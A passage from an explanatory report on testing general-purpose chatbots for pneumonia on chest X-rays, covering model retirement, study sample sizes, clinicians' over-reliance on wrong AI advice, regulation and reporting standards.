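Tests also tend to leave out the portable films of the sickest patients. Haupt and colleagues tested for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs only on films in which the beam passed from back to front. This makes the comparison cleaner, since the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front, as it usually does on portable films. But the results for these two findings do not cover most portable films.

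### Whether the model is still the same

A company that hosts a model can change it without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 to improve the style and quality of its responses. A hospital that used the model for X-rays would have had to repeat its tests to learn whether the model's answers about X-rays had also changed.

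Companies also withdraw models. Most of the published pneumonia tests used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has been removing in stages.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | The version called "chatgpt-4o-latest" left the programming interface |
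| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lost it in their custom GPTs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the first version, from May 2024, in the programming interface |
| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of the last two versions, from August and November 2024 |

The August 2025 removal date comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and the other dates come from OpenAI's own pages. OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o in February because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task, moved automatically to a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A doctor who had set one up to read X-rays would have started receiving answers from a different model without changing anything.

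OpenAI also scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4 Turbo for 23 October 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of shutdowns. The latest version of the list gives 11 December for o3 and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1. After that, GPT-6 Luna Decisions will be the only OpenAI model with a published accuracy on the Guangzhou films that customers can still use without a special arrangement. Some customers may be able to keep an older model for longer by arranging dedicated capacity. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

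Research on these models has often taken longer to appear than a hospital could wait. Prahallad and Prahallad's article on GPT-4o came out four months before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, and the lobar pneumonia results came out only one month before. Gillette and colleagues were faster, publishing in September 2025, three months after they finished testing, and Haupt and colleagues took about as long. Even so, OpenAI will remove o3 from its programming interface 15 months after Gillette and colleagues' article appeared.

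The same delay affects medical research on language models in general. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. It measured the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. The average grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of the period to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) at the end. Randomised trials used especially old models, with a median age of 21 months, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating.

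Slow trials may not be the main reason studies test outdated models. Among studies of models still under development, randomised trials were no further behind the newest models than other studies were, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag to researchers' choice of model. That comparison includes only 22 trials. They also group GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT in one family, so a trial whose abstract mentioned only "ChatGPT" may count as a test of a discontinued model even if the chat interface was already running a newer one. This would make the lag look larger than it is.

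*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in published evaluations with the best model available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability that combines many benchmarks. The median gap across papers was 10.45 points, but only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated the date of testing. The larger figure therefore depends partly on estimated dates, though researchers careful enough to report a date may also have chosen better models.

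A score from an older model may be too low for its successor, since newer models have mostly done better. But it can't show that the successor is safe, because a new model can also shift the decision threshold, as happened in the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs before switching.

### How many patients a precise test needs

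To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/d²

films with pneumonia. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of three percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 384. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, the hospital must enrol about 3,840 patients to find that many cases.

| Margin of error | Pneumonias needed | Patients needed at 10% prevalence |
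|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 350 |
| ±5 points | 138 | 1,380 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 3,840 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | 34,570 |

Specificity is much easier to estimate precisely than sensitivity, because most patients don't have pneumonia. In a sample of 3,840 patients, 384 of whom have pneumonia, the 3,456 without it are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within one point. But a hospital that wants to estimate sensitivity to within three points for children and adults separately needs 384 patients with pneumonia in each group.

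A department that X-rays 20 suitable patients a day would take 192 working days, or about nine months, to reach 3,840 patients. OpenAI gave three months' notice before GPT-4o's final shutdown, so a model could be shut down before its test ended.

Publicly available X-rays make large samples easy to get. With the 500 pneumonia cases in Chetla and colleagues' study, a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of under three percentage points. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* evaluated GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. Studies of AI for pneumonia that collect their own patient data, however, are often small. Zhu and colleagues mention examples with 69, 107 and 174 patients.

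The hospital also has to find out which of the 3,840 patients really had pneumonia, including those the model cleared. Suppose 100 patients have it and the model flags 85 of them. All flagged patients get a CT scan. The 15 the model missed go home, and only three return and are correctly diagnosed. The records then show 88 pneumonias, of which the model found 85, for an apparent sensitivity of 97% instead of 85%. To avoid this error, known as verification bias, the hospital must check at least a random sample of the patients the model cleared as carefully as those it flagged. The labels from these checks may also be unreliable.

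### What readers do with wrong advice

Benchmarks score the model's answer alone. In practice, a person usually acts on that answer, and which kind of error is most harmful depends on who that person is.

| Use | What happens with the answer | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | A doctor reads the film and compares | A wrong answer that changes a correct reading |
| Triage | The answer decides which film a radiologist reads first | A pneumonia that waits at the end of the queue |
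| Clinic without a radiologist | A nurse or doctor treats partly on the basis of the answer | A pneumonia that nobody treats |
| Patient at home | The patient decides whether to see a doctor | False reassurance |

Doctors can only correct the model's errors if they notice them, and several experiments show that they often don't. In *Do as AI say*, physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled part of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy under either label, even though radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI.

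Incorrect AI results can greatly increase radiologists' errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed 20.7–33.0%, depending on how the study presented the results. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, false positives rose from 51.4% to 80.5–86.0%. Radiologists called more than half of the normal cases abnormal even without AI, so the films or reading conditions were not typical of everyday work.

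Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

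Whether the model helps a reader overall depends on how often it is right. Let a be the model's accuracy, g the reader's gain in accuracy when the advice is right, and l the loss when it is wrong. Then

change in the reader's accuracy = a·g − (1 − a)·l

The model's advice raises doctors' accuracy on average if a > l/(g + l), where a is the model's accuracy, g is the gain from correct advice and l is the loss from wrong advice. For example, if correct advice raises doctors' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, the model must be right more than 75% of the time. GPT-4o's published accuracies on the Guangzhou films, 58.5–74%, are below that level, and GPT-4.1's 80% is above it. These values of g and l are invented, but a hospital could measure them by testing its own doctors with right and wrong advice.

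Explanations may not help doctors recognise wrong AI advice. A University of Michigan experiment gave clinicians deliberately biased AI advice about patients with acute respiratory failure. One model, for example, tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. According to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image explanations showing that the model was using irrelevant features did not prevent a drop in accuracy.

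Written explanations like a chatbot's may make the problem worse. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each read 80 chest X-rays. A trained model suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia or collapsed lung tissue, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw its suggestions alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with the text than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points lower than with both. They still liked the text best, and they judged the model to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although its accuracy was the same.

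Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the suggestion was wrong but the text was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the suggestion than when they saw no explanation. A model that correctly describes a pale area at the lung base but wrongly calls it pneumonia may therefore mislead a doctor more than one that describes nothing. Checking that explanations match the image would not solve this. However, when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants did better with text than with heatmaps, because they agreed with the model more readily. Across all cases, Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference between the four conditions.

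The best evidence for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases with CT or MRI images. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. A diagnosis alone added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was significant. The list also misled radiologists the most. When its first entry was wrong, they adopted it in 63–80% of cases, compared with about 30% for a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

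Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate answers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a plain answer, and 13 when it gave a list and only the first entry was counted. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally accurate, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Kayser and colleagues used the same suggestions in every condition, so their result is better evidence about the effect of the explanations themselves. But their readers were not radiologists and their explanations came from a small trained model, so neither study shows how a radiologist would respond to a current chatbot's explanation of a chest X-ray.

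In another experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, GPT-4o was right in 27% of cases when it received the chest images, while GPT-5 was right in 76% when it received radiologists' written descriptions instead. Because the models also differed, the change in input may not explain the whole gap. The result still suggests that a model's advice can be much better when a radiologist reads the film first, and a clinic without a radiologist has nobody to write such descriptions.

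### Whether better answers make patients healthier

A correct classification helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. If a doctor has already prescribed antibiotics because of a child's fever and fast breathing, correctly classifying the X-ray as pneumonia doesn't help the child. It can even do harm, for example if the pneumonia is viral and the doctor prescribes antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.

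The direct way to measure benefit is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients' doctors see the model's answer. The researchers then compare deaths, hospital admissions, courses of antibiotics or days of illness. Such trials need many patients, because most people recover either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a risk from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

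patients. Detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 in each group.

No randomised trial of an unmodified general-purpose model reading chest X-rays appears to have been published. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted only 84 randomised trials, across all medical uses of language models, in the 11,628 publications they reviewed. The closest study is a prospective one at several hospitals, which tested a chest X-ray system based on DeepSeek's general-purpose model Janus-Pro. The system's developers had adapted Janus-Pro to chest X-rays, so the study provides little evidence of how an unmodified model would perform.

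Most studies of AI in radiology reporting use measures such as whether experts accept a report or how long it takes to write, which don't show whether a patient recovered sooner. In one chest X-ray study reviewed by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and the rates of missed findings were 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. In another study in the review, AI help cut the reading time for brain MRI scans from 61 to 53 seconds, but in a third, radiologists spent 18 seconds editing AI-drafted conclusions, compared with 12 seconds in the ordinary way.

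### Who is responsible

In both the United States and the European Union, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker intends it for. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease. A 2016 amendment exempts some software that advises health professionals, but not software intended to analyse medical images. A company therefore normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a pneumonia detector for X-rays.

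The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies a similar test based on a product's "intended purpose", which is the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions or in advertising. Software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

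A general chatbot can answer questions about X-rays even if its maker has not declared that purpose. Besides the warning in its developer guide, OpenAI has usage policies dated October 2025 that prohibit tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. Haupt and colleagues state that the three commercial models they tested are not approved medical devices. Another company that built a pneumonia detector on one of these models and sold it to hospitals would be the manufacturer and would have to obtain the authorisation. A doctor who pastes an X-ray into the chat window has no such manufacturer to rely on.

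A disclaimer may not settle a product's intended use, because US regulators can also consider the company's other statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. Gillette and colleagues mention that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, encouraged users in October 2024 to submit medical images to it. It is unclear whether a regulator would count this as evidence of intended use. Gillette and colleagues also consider it unresolved whether the clinician or the developer would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

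The invitation is one of the few concrete signs that people use chatbots this way, and there seem to be no reliable figures on how many upload X-rays. Patients have the opportunity, since many electronic record systems let them see their images at once, often before a doctor has looked at them. Gillette and colleagues report that patients increasingly prefer this early access, and expect anxious patients to ask a chatbot while they wait and busy doctors to be tempted as well.

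Another concern is that users will keep asking until they get the answer they want. If an unstable model calls a film "normal" 28% of the time, a patient who asks four times has a 73% chance of seeing "normal" at least once (1 − 0.72⁴).

### What studies must report

Reporting checklists specify what a paper has to contain. STARD-AI covers the diagnostic accuracy of AI, CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, and TRIPOD-LLM covers language models in healthcare. For a pneumonia test, a reader needs at least the exact model version, the dates of testing, the full prompt, the image size, and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. Readers could easily have corrected the misprinted specificity in Chetla and colleagues' letter if it had included those four counts.

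Many papers omit the model version or the date of testing. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that, among studies that named a model, 68% gave a version or something equivalent, but only half of the randomised trials did. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 studies and found that 54 gave the date when researchers questioned the chatbot. Gringras and Salahshoor found this date in 18.4% of the papers they read in full. A hosted model can change while keeping the same name, so a result without a date can't be attributed to a particular system.

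Following a reporting checklist does not guarantee a clear result. Gillette and colleagues followed the 2015 version of STARD, which is not specific to AI, and published their full prompt. But they chose not to tabulate the models' answers against the labels, because each film had eight readings, which often differed.

Huang and colleagues planned to pool the results of 101 studies of language models that write or edit medical imaging reports, but no outcome had two studies with matching definitions, tasks and usable data. Thirty-six of the studies were on chest X-rays, and only five of the 101 were prospective or took place in routine work. The review judged the risk of bias to be moderate in 15 studies, high in 72, serious in 14 and low in none. These grades are rough because the team used its own scheme for the 68 technical studies and did not measure how well the two reviewers agreed.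 The studies also concern written reports, and a yes-or-no pneumonia test would be easier to standardise.

All of those 68 studies handled failed outputs inadequately, making this their most common fault. If a model gives a usable answer for 80 of 100 films and 68 of those answers are right, its accuracy is 85% when failed outputs are excluded but 68% when they are counted as wrong.

### Places without a radiologist

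A serious argument against requiring full trials before anyone uses these models is that many poor regions have no radiologist to read the film. The fair comparison there is with a nurse, a general doctor or nobody. A model that would worsen care at a Seoul hospital could still improve it at a clinic in one of these regions. Trials take years, and children die of untreated pneumonia in the meantime. By the time a trial ends, the company may have replaced the model with a better one, in which case the clinic will have waited for evidence about a product it can't use.

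Some evidence supports this. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for doctors who are not radiologists, whom such a clinic is likely to have. But the participants received only correct advice, so the experiment measured the gain g and not the loss l. The loss may be largest in these clinics, because wrong advice impaired inexperienced readers the most in the mammography experiment, and a clinic without a radiologist has nobody to catch the error.

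Whether the model would help also depends on what the clinic does now. If health workers already treat every child with a cough and fast breathing, the model can't find many more children to treat. It would mainly rule out pneumonia in some of those children, and any child it wrongly ruled out would go untreated because of the model. If the clinic treats hardly anyone, even a mediocre model could save lives. Someone has to measure current practice to know which case is closer to the truth.

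There is a strong case against requiring a new outcome trial for every version of a model, but only a weak one against requiring some local testing. A clinic or health ministry could begin with a silent trial, in which the model classifies every X-ray but nobody acts on its answers, so its errors can't affect patients. If the results are good, all the clinics could then adopt the model in stages, in random order, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

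Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. For pneumonia, a region could keep films from about 384 confirmed cases and a similar number from other patients, including some with collapsed lung tissue or heart failure, and store them where no developer can train on them. When a company announced that it was shutting down a model, the region could test the successor on these films within days and set a new threshold on a separate group of films. The region would need to add new films periodically because patients and X-ray machines also change. Building the set would cost much more than downloading the Guangzhou files, but most of the cost would come only once, and three months' notice would then be enough to test a replacement.
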